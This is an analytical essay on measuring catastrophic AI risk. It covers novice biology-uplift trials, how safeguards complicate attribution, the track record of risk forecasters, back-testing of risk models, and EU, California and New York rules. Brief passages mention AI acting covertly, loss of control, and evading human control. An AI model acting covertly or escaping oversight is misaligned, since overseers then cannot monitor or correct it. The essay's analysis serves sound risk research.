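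The AI models made mistakes too. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, used participants' chats and notebooks to reconstruct what they had done. One task started with a planning decision that people could make entirely at a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as getting it right, but Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 went on to use a workable plan. Twelve people completed the task, so the success rate at the hands-on part could be as high as 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56). The people who planned well may have been better at lab work, in which case a good plan would help everyone else less than the 41% suggests. But models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so the same trial might find a larger effect today.

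Most of the newer evidence comes from tasks done on computers. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a 2026 study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on eight sets of digital tasks as novices with only the internet. The review concludes that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. The AI company Reflection is in the early stages of running laboratory trials for more capable models, according to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

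### From skill to risk

Before the results came out, Parry and colleagues asked 77 experts and superforecasters to predict what percentage of each group would complete the core tasks.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists (median forecast) | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters (median forecast) | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters (median forecast) | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

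The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, though there were only 17 virologists. The whole panel's median forecasts imply that AI would multiply the success rate by 2.25, and the trial was too imprecise to rule that out. But the panel clearly overestimated how many people would succeed. Its forecast for the AI group implied that about 21 of the 77 members would finish, and four did.

This changed the forecasters' estimates of risk only a little. Their median for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the median of the 15 who had predicted the trial most accurately fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. The whole panel put the risk at 0.7% if a future trial showed a fivefold uplift, with 25% of novices succeeding with AI and 5% without it. That is still only a little more than double the original 0.3%.

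The main reason for such a weak link is probably that novices with AI account for only part of the risk. The question covered any human-caused outbreak that kills 100,000 people or does $1 trillion in damage. That includes laboratory accidents and attacks by states or trained scientists, which don't depend much on how well novices do. The numbers fit this explanation. If a third of the 0.3% comes from novices and grows in proportion to their success rate, a fivefold increase takes that third from 0.1% to 0.5%, and the total to 0.7%. A tenfold increase, with half of all novices succeeding, would take the total to 1.2%, close to the 1.3% that the forecasters gave. (Nobody asked them to split their estimates this way, so the third is just a share that happens to fit.)

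In GovAI's model of bioterrorism, eleven times as many capable people meant almost seven times the risk. Risk follows the number of capable people much more closely in this model because it covers only individuals and very small groups. Luca Righetti, who built the model, was also a senior author of the trial.

An attacker also needs more than skill. Active Site gave every participant a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials. A real attacker would have to obtain both without anyone noticing, but might have much longer than the trial's eight weeks. The trial therefore doesn't set an upper or a lower limit on what someone could do outside it.

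Some forecasters may also have assumed that an alarming result would lead companies and governments to tighten their safeguards, which would hold the risk down. Others may have treated the result as a sign of how fast AI was improving, which would explain why similar success rates came with different risk estimates. At first, the median forecaster expected 27% of the AI group to succeed and put the risk at 0.3%. Later, the forecasters thought that 25% succeeding in a future trial would mean a risk of 0.7%. A rise from 5% to 25% between two trials would be evidence of rapid progress in AI, whereas 27% in the first trial might have meant mainly that the tasks were easier than people thought.

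Forecasters can assign different levels of risk to the same success rate, depending on what they think caused it and what they expect to follow. There is therefore no fixed formula for converting uplift into risk.

### When everyone already has AI

Uplift is the improvement over the other tools available, so it depends on what those tools are. In the 2025 trial, Hong and colleagues tried to keep AI away from the comparison group, which had internet access. They blocked AI services on the participants' devices and on the network, including the AI summaries that search engines show above their results. Four of the group's 76 members still reported occasionally using AI tools to study, though leaving them out didn't change the conclusions. Few people outside a trial now search the internet with AI blocked, and a would-be attacker has no reason to.

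The comparison group's 6.6% is still useful. One of the trial's organisers, writing for METR (2026), points out that experts had disagreed a lot about what novices could do without AI, and that future trials can now be compared with a measured figure. But that figure will also become outdated, because later comparison groups will include people who have spent years learning with AI.

Developers have started to compare new models with existing ones. Reflection, for example, tested whether its Beam model helps novices plan how to build a virus more than the existing AI model Kimi K3 does. This comparison is sensible for a company deciding whether to release a model, because if attackers can already use Kimi K3, only the extra help from Beam would add to the risk.

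Comparing each new AI model only with the previous one can miss a large cumulative change. If each of five new models makes novices 20% more likely to succeed than the one before, every developer can truthfully report a small effect, while the success rate rises to about two and a half times its original level. Someone estimating the overall risk from AI needs the total effect. Novices who have never used AI could provide the baseline for measuring it, but they are getting harder to find.

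Reflection compared two AI models in a trial and concluded that neither offers novices material help with biological weapons. The comparison can't support that conclusion by itself, because it doesn't show what people would have managed without either model. The trial also establishes little because it had few participants, one significant outlier and no laboratory work.

### Safeguards that arrive with the danger

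In hospitals, patients on the strongest drugs often die at higher rates than other patients, because doctors give those drugs to the sickest people. A naive comparison would make the drugs look harmful. Comparing AI models raises the same problem, since companies add the strongest safeguards to the most dangerous ones.

In its September 2026 safety report for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic wrote that it couldn't say with full confidence whether the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe. It decided to treat the model as though it would, as it had with earlier models, and applied matching protections, including automatic filters that check conversations as they happen and security against theft of the model. Anthropic judges that the catastrophic risk with these measures is low but not negligible.

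Harm might have stayed low only because safeguards improved as models became more capable. An observer who saw only that there had been no epidemics could therefore be badly wrong to conclude that the capability isn't dangerous or that the safeguards are an unnecessary expense.

Testers can partly separate what a model can do from the effect of its safeguards by switching the safeguards off. Active Site did this in its trial, and Anthropic used a version without the usual safeguards for most of its tests with human participants. Measuring how well the safeguards work against real attackers would require letting some attackers use the model without them, which no responsible company would do.

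A METR publication advises companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because good safeguards take months to build. This is the right policy, but it makes attribution harder, because if safeguards are always in place before the danger appears, nobody sees what would have happened without them.

The risk of losing control of AI is harder to study in trials than the risk of an engineered pandemic. For pandemics, researchers can at least test one step, a novice's attempt at laboratory work, with and without AI. Loss of control involves no human attacker whose performance they could compare in this way. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is somewhat better than earlier models at acting covertly, but judges that this doesn't raise the risk from AI systems acting against their developers' intentions. Its estimate could be unchanged because the new ability is too weak to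 matter, or because better oversight makes up for it.

### Harm that moves or never happens

A safeguard can work as intended and still leave the total risk unchanged. If Anthropic bans a user for work that could contribute to biological weapons, that person might give up, or might switch to a competitor's model or to one that anyone can download. Anthropic can't tell from its own records which of these happened, because the user disappears from them in each case. Measuring the net effect would require tracking banned users across companies, which no company can do alone.

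Restrictions on a tool may also lose their effect as other tools improve. *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes a test by Britain's AI Security Institute of whether AI agents can recreate specialised biology tools that developers have published only in part. Policies can also shift risk. Forecasters at the 2023 policy workshop expected limits on computing power to slow AI progress but also to leave more developers competing for the lead.

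None of the five cases that Anthropic published led to an epidemic, but that outcome doesn't show whether banning the accounts made a difference. Portside notes that the AI had only sped up the users' access to knowledge, which wouldn't have got them past the physical work. The bans prevented nothing if that work would have stopped the users anyway, but they may have mattered enormously if it wouldn't have.

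More years without a disaster would provide little evidence about whether safeguards work. The 2025 biorisk study estimates the yearly risk of a large epidemic at 1.25% with highly capable AI, and at 0.4% if strong safeguards are also in place. At those rates, the chance of going ten years without a large epidemic would be 96% if the safeguards worked and 88% if they were missing or useless.

### Whether defence will keep pace

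The best argument that defence will keep pace is that AI may be most useful to skilled people. Novices in the trial struggled partly because they couldn't tell good advice from bad, a problem that trained researchers have much less often. Most trained researchers with access to a good laboratory don't want to hurt anyone, so if AI does help skilled people most, it should help defence more than attack. Anthropic tested a version of this idea by having five biologists with doctorates work with AI specialists for 16 hours on new ways to resist engineered pathogens, to see whether such teams could match the world's leading experts.

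The forecasters expect novices to improve only slowly, too. Their median prediction was that 7% of the AI group would succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. That would give defenders several years. If a trial finds that a model is more dangerous than its developer believed, a developer that still controls the model can also quickly tighten its safeguards while it is in use. METR's author thinks a few months of higher risk in the meantime may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely.

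Pessimists can reply that several of these barriers are temporary. The reanalysis suggests that bad advice from 2025 models accounted for part of what looked like a lack of practical skill. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock, Mak and their co-authors (2026) warn biosecurity specialists against relying on attackers' inexperience, because the simplest kinds of misuse require only basic laboratory skills. They work at SecureBio, which exists to prevent pandemics, but they also draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience.

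Machines may take over some of the physical work. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn ordinary written requests into experiments and run the equipment. Turner says this lowers the barriers to both useful and risky research. However, people built and restocked the laboratory and dealt with some breakdowns, and its developers haven't shown that a novice could use it for anything dangerous. Developers of general AI models are also exploring whether AI can do laboratory work. OpenAI's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra included a simulation of how much the model could carry out by itself, according to *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026). If AI can direct the work without a skilled person, a trial of how well novices follow its advice will no longer measure the relevant risk.

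Evidence about the danger may also come too late. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and AI companies released four new leading models during it. METR recommends a large trial about every six months, alongside quicker tests for each new model. That would shorten the delay in measuring how much AI helps novices, but trials of whether it helps teams of experts will be considerably harder to design. Developers also can't recall a model that people have already downloaded if a later trial shows it is dangerous.

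AI's benefits to defenders may arrive most slowly where they matter most, such as in producing vaccines. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports that scientists use AI heavily but that it helps them less with laboratory work. Defenders have to develop a vaccine in the laboratory, test it in clinical trials, get it approved and manufacture it, whereas attackers don't need a regulator's approval.

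Much of this disagreement is about timing, because defences could lag behind threats for years before overtaking them. The same development can therefore have a harmful, neutral or beneficial net effect, depending on the period an estimate covers. For example, the yearly risk of a catastrophe might be 0.3% without AI, while AI might raise it to 0.9% for five years before better defences permanently lower it to 0.1%.

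| Period | Risk without AI | Risk with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.5% | 4.4% |
| 20 years | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| 50 years | 13.9% | 8.6% |

With these invented rates, AI triples the risk over the next five years but lowers the total risk over the next 50 by more than a third. About half of the 50-year risk with AI falls in the first five years, and if the better defences arrived a year earlier, the total would fall from 8.6% to 7.9%.

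## Checking the estimates against what happened

The next ten years probably won't settle a disagreement about the risk of an epidemic. In the 2025 biorisk study, the median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched top virologists on a troubleshooting test. The chance of ten years without such an epidemic is 0.997^10, or 97%, at the lower rate and 0.985^10, or 86%, at the higher one. A decade without one is likely at either rate, so it would be only weak evidence for the lower rate.

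Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely would still give the higher one a 47% chance after ten years without a catastrophe. Lowering that to 5% would take more than 240 such years, with both rates staying constant throughout.

An epidemic would be stronger evidence. A decade with at least one epidemic is 4.7 times as likely at the higher rate, so the same person would go from 50% to 83% confident in the higher rate. But at least 100,000 people would have died, and the lower rate could still be right.

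Researchers therefore score other things, such as the same people's short-term forecasts and old warnings whose deadlines have passed.

### The tournament's early results

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions from the 2022 forecasting tournament had answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, participants had underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters had underestimated it most. On four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts 24.6%. The biggest surprise was AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

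I'd count these as roughly one mistake, because anyone who expected slow AI progress in 2022 would have done badly on all four.

Participants were too optimistic about climate technology, experts more so than superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters' median forecast was 32 times that amount, and the experts' was 60 times.

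Across all 38 questions, the groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than members of the public. However, individual forecasters didn't beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. A rule that always predicts no change will score well every year until a catastrophe, so beating it on ordinary questions is a poor test of whether someone can predict one.

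The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. There was weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change rule, but no evidence that they beat the trend.

The Institute also found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk, and none of the correlations it measured was statistically significant. Reciprocal scoring had seemed to favour the low estimates, because the people who best predicted others' views thought extinction from AI less likely. Accuracy about real events is a better test, and it gives no reason to prefer the high or the low estimates. However, 38 questions are too few to rule out a modest link.

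The superforecasters underestimated AI progress, which is a reason to raise their low estimates of AI risk, but perhaps not by much. When LEAP's median expert assumed rapid progress, their estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2050 rose from 2% to 5%. The experts' estimate of extinction from AI was eight times the superforecasters', so a similar correction would still leave the superforecasters' estimate well below the experts'.

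More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%.

### Eighteen months of AI forecasts

Forecasters kept underestimating AI progress after the tournament. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, and AI experts underestimated it less. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Developments they predicted for six months ahead tended to take six to 18 months.

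Todd, a member of LEAP, expected faster AI progress than most of the panel but still underestimated it. He forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July.

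The largest miss was in mathematical research. In December 2024, over 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026, OpenAI published its AI's computer-checked solution to a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow.

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the faster trend and the slower one. He also hadn't fully appreciated that steady progress can multiply a low benchmark score. The same amount of progress that doubles a score from 2% to 4% can later double it from 10% to 20%, so a forecast of another two points will be far too low.

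"Almost everyone" is a bit strong, though, since the median forecast for FrontierMath in one survey about 2025 was 40% and the result was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The same forecasters were 20 percentage points too low on a cybersecurity benchmark. Their FrontierMath forecast for the end of 2025 was higher than Todd's for a year later, so how accurate forecasters look depends a lot on which ones you score.

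Some forecasts were also too fast. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described AI reaching superintelligence within about three years. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later revised the figure to about 75%. That is still fairly accurate for a scenario many people considered extreme.

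### Warnings that didn't come true

Some estimates have also overstated the danger. For *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (2005), the US senator Richard Lugar asked 132 security specialists about nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological attacks, and 85 replied. He asked for the probability of "a major biological terrorist attack that inflicts numerous fatalities", and used similar words for chemical attacks. For radiological attacks, he asked about a terrorist "dirty bomb" that affects a major portion of a city. Only the nuclear question also covered attacks by governments.

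| Event within ten years | Median answer | Average answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack with a nuclear explosion | 20% | 29.2% | None |
| Major biological terrorist attack | 20% | 32.6% | None |
| Major chemical terrorist attack | 15% | 30.5% | None |
| Dirty bomb affecting much of a city | 40% | 39.8% | None |
| Countries newly acquiring nuclear weapons | 4 | 4.0 | 1 (North Korea) |

The outcomes for the four kinds of attack come from *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Booker, Baxter and Scouras, 2024), a review for Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory. Whether an attack counts depends on the exact wording. A sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus in 2013, but it wouldn't count as terrorism because Western governments blamed the Syrian state. The term "numerous fatalities" is not defined.

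The absence of attacks is weaker evidence against the experts than it looks, because someone who gives an attack a 20% chance also gives an 80% chance that it won't happen. Purely as an illustration, Booker and colleagues combined the experts' answers with the years without an attack, and the average ten-year estimate for a nuclear attack fell only from 29.2% to 23.2%. A decade without an attack proved wrong only the respondents who had answered 100%, as four did for a nuclear attack.

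Lugar also suggested that the combined risk of at least one such attack was as high as 50% over five years and 70% over ten. Booker and colleagues couldn't work out where these figures came from. They may have been calculated by treating the four median answers as independent, which gives 48% and 67%, although Lugar warned that the risks weren't independent. By 2024, almost two decades had passed without an attack. If the risk were 70% a decade, the chance of going that long without one would be only about 10%, so the combined figure was probably too high.

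The question about new nuclear powers is a better test because its answer is a number of countries, so we can measure how far off the forecasts were. Most experts correctly expected one or two new nuclear powers within five years, as North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006. But about 78% expected between two and five within ten years, and almost three-quarters expected between four and ten within 20. No other country had become a nuclear power by 2025. Only three of the 63 people who answered the 20-year question had predicted fewer than two.

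Some respondents had doubts fairly early. About six months before the first deadline, one of them looked back in Arms Control Wonk's *Experts Predict 2010 Will Be Terrible* (2009) on the group's "pessimistic findings."

The experts may have been too pessimistic because of how they were chosen. Lugar was campaigning for more work against proliferation and picked specialists whose opinions he valued, and none of them thought their country was spending too much on it. But the programmes they supported may also have prevented attacks. The survey didn't ask the experts to explain their probabilities, so nobody can check whether they overestimated terrorists' abilities, terrorists' interest in such weapons or the weakness of the defences.

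Lugar wrote that the survey was "not meant to be a scientific poll". Booker and colleagues found 119 later documents that cited it, and only 14 of them explicitly criticised its methods or results.

### Errors about capability and errors about harm

The AI forecasts were mostly too low and the Lugar survey's estimates were probably too high, but these errors are compatible. Forecasts of AI progress concern what a system can do under test conditions, and well-funded companies are working hard to raise test scores. A catastrophe usually also depends on factors such as attackers' motives and the defences against attack.

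The same contrast appears in biology, where AI passed the virology test years earlier than most forecasters expected, but novices with AI did much worse in the laboratory trial than forecasters expected.

The two kinds of error can cancel out. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that AI gains a dangerous ability and a 5% chance that this would lead to catastrophe, for an overall risk of 1%. If the right figures were 80% and 1.25%, the overall risk would also be 1%. After reading Todd's results, the forecaster might correct the first number but not the second, which would raise the estimate to 4% and make it less accurate.

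The gap between AI's capability and its impact can vary with how impact is measured. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. But AI companies' revenue, which also measures AI's effect on the world, grew faster than expected. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, forecasters' combined predictions for 2025 were about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue, and too high on AI's prominence as a public issue.

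That last error could affect risk estimates, because some people give low ones on the assumption that the public will demand action. People will also underestimate the risk if they overestimate how quickly the world will build air filters and vaccine factories, as the tournament's forecasters did with hydrogen and carbon capture. Two climate technologies are weak evidence that they will make this mistake, but pandemic defences also need equipment, money and construction.

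### From ordinary questions to rare ones

Someone can win forecasting tournaments without being good at estimating very small probabilities. Many tournaments use the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If an event doesn't happen, a forecast of 30% scores 0.09 and one of 60% scores 0.36, a difference of 0.27. The scores for forecasts of 0.1% and 1% differ by only about 0.0001. The difference between 0.1% and 1% may matter more for decisions about catastrophe, since one risk is ten times the other, but it has almost no effect on who wins.

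Sentinel is a group that specialises in warning about rare disasters. It recruits forecasters from Samotsvety, a team with a strong tournament record, to follow current events. Sentinel says these forecasters alert an emergency response team if a risk looks high enough. In October 2026, after a laboratory worker in Siberia died of suspected plague, Sentinel's forecasters gave a 0.7% chance of more than 1,000 plague deaths worldwide in the next 12 months, with a range of 0.1% to 2%.

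In *Top Forecasters On The Plague*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) compared this estimate with those of two AI forecasting systems, FutureSearch (1%) and Preseen (0.2%). According to FutureSearch, the worst year between 2019 and 2025 had 79 deaths, so 1,000 would be about 13 times as many. All three estimates put the risk at 1% or less, which is useful to someone reading a frightening news story. But the highest is five times the lowest, and all three make a year without a large outbreak at least 99% likely, so such a year would do little to show which is most accurate.

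Alexander calls Sentinel's record "excellent" and discloses having given the group a grant. The praise seems to rest mostly on its forecasters' success in tournaments, since Sentinel's own warnings don't appear to have a published score. Such a score would be useful. If the group gave a 1% chance to each of 1,000 unrelated events, about ten should happen, and two or 30 would suggest that the forecasts were wrong. With only 100 events, there would be a 37% chance that none happened even if 1% was the right probability for each.

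Pooling forecasts tests whether events the group gives a 1% chance happen about 1% of the time. It wouldn't show whether the group is right about a particular danger, or about one unlike those its forecasts have been scored on. Another blog post by Alexander (2026), *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, treats this as an open question for AI forecasters, which now match the best humans on ordinary questions. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI models did significantly worse on conditional questions, which estimates of a safeguard's effect depend on.

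Forecasting skill has failed to carry over to AI progress. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. One surprise could be bad luck, but this one followed several years of errors in the same direction.

Scoring also tests forecasts only on the questions that somebody thought to ask. Erika Mouynes (2026), in *Scoring a decade of Wall Street and political-risk forecasts*, graded 135 year-ahead outlooks and found that only 16% named the event that later moved markets. A forecaster could be well calibrated on every listed danger and still miss a more important one that was not on the list.

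### Testing models on the past

Modellers can back-test a risk model by giving it only the information available at some past date, then comparing its results with what happened next. This works best for frequent harms such as cybercrime, where a single year can provide thousands of incidents.

Checking pandemic estimates against the past has the same problem as waiting to see what happens. The yearly chances are so low that decades can easily pass without an epidemic even if the estimates are right. GovAI's model puts the yearly chance that a lone attacker starts an epidemic without advanced AI at 0.15%, with a range of 0.02% to 1.4%. If that chance had applied for the past 50 years, there would have been a 93% chance of no such epidemic, or 49% at the top of the range. Fifty years without one therefore doesn't rule out even the highest figure. The test is even weaker than these percentages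 suggest, because far fewer people had the necessary skills 50 years ago.

A modeller could instead test an earlier step, such as the number of people who try to start an epidemic. Attempts should be more common than epidemics, but the records are incomplete. Police may stop an attacker without publishing the details, and a failed attempt may go unnoticed. Governments also have reasons to hide accidents. In the Siberian case, Russian authorities denied a laboratory accident and reported pneumonia of unknown cause, so anyone compiling a list of laboratory leaks has to decide whether to include it.

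Missing records can make it hard to tell whether a model is accurate. Suppose a model predicts 100 incidents in a year and the database has 60. The prediction is right if victims reported 60% of incidents, but much too high if they reported all of them. Trends can also be misleading, because if the share of incidents that victims report rises from 30% to 60%, the recorded total doubles even if the actual number stays the same. For AI risk, another problem is that victims often have no way to know whether the attacker used AI, so their reports may not mention it.

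Hindsight is hard to remove when testing a model against past attacks, because the modeller already knows which attacks happened and may unintentionally choose steps that fit them. The fairest test is to publish the model's predictions first and then wait to see what happens, though for cybercrime a year or two might be enough.

Even perfect records couldn't show what would have happened under a different policy. The Forecasting Research Institute is trying to address this with *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on many times, then compare the decision's actual effect with the forecast. Alexander acknowledges that the real world is harder to forecast than a game. The hope is that the gap in difficulty between ordinary, conditional and causal questions is similar in both, but so far that is an assumption.

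## Whether the estimates should guide policy

Europe and California now expect the largest AI developers to assess catastrophic risk, but neither requires them to express the risk as a probability. In the European Union, a company can meet some of its duties under the AI Act by following a voluntary code of practice. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is the part of the code for the most advanced general-purpose models. A company that signs it agrees to write scenarios for each large-scale risk, use them to model the risk, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. The company may release the model only if it judges the risk acceptable after allowing a safety margin for mistakes. The estimate can be a range of percentages with a range of damage in euros, or just a word such as "moderate" or "critical".

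The code calls for "state of the art" methods of modelling and estimating risk. Jackson and colleagues point out that it doesn't define the phrase and that there is no consensus on what the state of the art is. If one company ran thousands of simulations and another held a panel discussion, a regulator would struggle to prove that the second had done too little.

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Its threshold for catastrophe is far lower than those in the forecasting studies. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the law's text, which defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve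 the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading human control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful oversight. The definition doesn't specify how likely the harm must be for the risk to count as material. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a summary of their risk assessments and the results with each new frontier model.

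The law also includes a version of uplift by excluding risks from information that people can already get in a similar form from sources other than foundation models. A company therefore can't claim this exemption just because a competitor's AI already gives the same answers, which avoids comparing each new model only with the last one.

SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. It is easier to show that a percentage is misleading than that an adjective is, so this rule may encourage a cautious company to describe risk with adjectives instead of percentages.

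New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act will require large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing risk, and to report safety incidents, according to another law firm, Davis Polk. A draft federal bill could cut the act short by overriding state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). The bill would also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models.

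Companies can meet demands like these with words instead of numbers. In its September 2026 report on Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, Anthropic judged the catastrophic risk from chemical and biological weapons to be low but not negligible with its safeguards in place. A reader can't tell whether "low" means 1% or 1 in 10,000, or whether another company would mean the same by it.

The 2023 edition of Britain's National Risk Register sorts risks into five bands of likelihood: below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and above 25%. For malicious attacks, these cover a two-year period. The experts' median of 0.3% a year for a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths comes to 0.6% over two years, in the second-lowest band. Their estimate rises to 1.25% a year if AI lets half of non-experts make influenza virus, which comes to 2.5% over two years, one band higher. But disagreement about the baseline spans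 more than one band. In the later survey of 77 people, the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1% a year, or 0.01% to 2% over two years, which covers the lowest three bands.

### The case against using the numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't rely on estimates of the chance that AI wipes out humanity. They don't object to forecasting for research or to help private companies. But they argue that a democratic government needs to justify restricting people's freedom for the restriction to be legitimate, and that it can't do so with a probability unless someone can explain how it was derived. Their example is a restriction on publishing AI models openly, which would burden particular people and companies to prevent a speculative harm.

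Narayanan and Kapoor see only three ways to justify a probability, and they reject all three for human extinction from AI. The first is induction, which an insurer uses to estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Induction requires a reference class, a set of past events similar enough to the event being predicted. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes for AI. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps predict whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

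Defenders of forecasting answer that governments also have to plan for nuclear escalation, although countries have used nuclear weapons in only one war. They add that forecasters can be useful even when precedents are poor. Forecasters on Metaculus put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34% in mid-December 2021 and 70% on 11 February 2022, 13 days before the invasion, while some commentators were still writing that it wouldn't happen. But this example gives little support to estimates of human extinction, because it is one success picked out afterwards and countries have invaded their neighbours many times.

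The objection is weaker for smaller disasters and for pandemics, because there are records of cyberattacks, laboratory accidents, natural pandemics and attempts at bioterrorism. GovAI's model draws on some of them. The records are poor guides to an engineered pandemic, but they're better than nothing.

The second way to estimate a risk is to deduce it from a theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk from a huge asteroid even though nobody has seen one hit, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to larger ones. Data from nuclear tests helps them work out how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky long enough to ruin agriculture. There is no comparable theory of AI. Some researchers estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but Narayanan and Kapoor note that this doesn't address loss of control.

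This objection also applies to risk models. Carlsmith used judgement to assign a probability to each of his six premises, although he set them out like a deduction. Listing the premises partly meets the demand for an explanation because readers can challenge them, but the resulting estimate can still be badly wrong.

That leaves subjective judgement, where forecasters ask others to trust a number they don't fully explain. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of superforecasters put it close to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that the two figures differ by a factor of at least 100. They also read the forecasters' written reasons and found the kind of speculation anyone might offer about superintelligent AI.

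They argue that a track record can't show which forecasters to trust about rare events. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. By their calculation, it would take around 100 million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and a trillion under another, to be 95% sure that the more accurate forecaster gets the better score.

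I think this overstates the problem.

Their two forecasters answer different questions, so most of the difference between the scores is luck. If both answered the same questions, much of the luck would cancel out, and roughly 1,000 questions about unrelated events with a true probability below 1% would be enough to identify someone who habitually exaggerates rare dangers. A tournament of that size would be large but possible. The argument does hold for human extinction, because no tournament can show whether skill at forecasting ordinary rare events carries over to it.

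Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. They argue that people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to work on it, and that people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. The skew at the February 2026 summit supports this argument. They add that some scoring rules set no limit on the penalty for giving 0% to something that happens, so they expect an unsure forecaster to choose the higher end of the range. In a footnote, they say more precisely that forecasters score best under these rules by reporting the mean of their range, though the median may be closer to what we'd call their true belief. But the mean is the right figure to act on, as in the example with two coins, so reporting it isn't a bias.

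### Uncertainty in both directions

A reader commented under Narayanan and Kapoor's essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that it's low. The same objection applies to their conclusion that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and "likely to increase x-risk" (existential risk). They leave the argument for this conclusion to a later essay, but it is also a claim about the probability of an unprecedented event, so it needs the same kind of support as the estimates they reject.

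The essay gives a better answer in another footnote: governments would be restricting freedom because of high estimates, so the people who want the restrictions have to prove their case, and the essay doesn't need to examine reasons why the risk might be underestimated. This rule tells governments what to do when the evidence is inconclusive, but it doesn't reduce the risk. The European code of practice leans the other way, recognising an important role for the precautionary principle where scientific data doesn't yet allow a complete assessment. The choice between these defaults depends on how bad it would be to restrict AI needlessly compared with failing to restrict it in time, which no forecast can settle.

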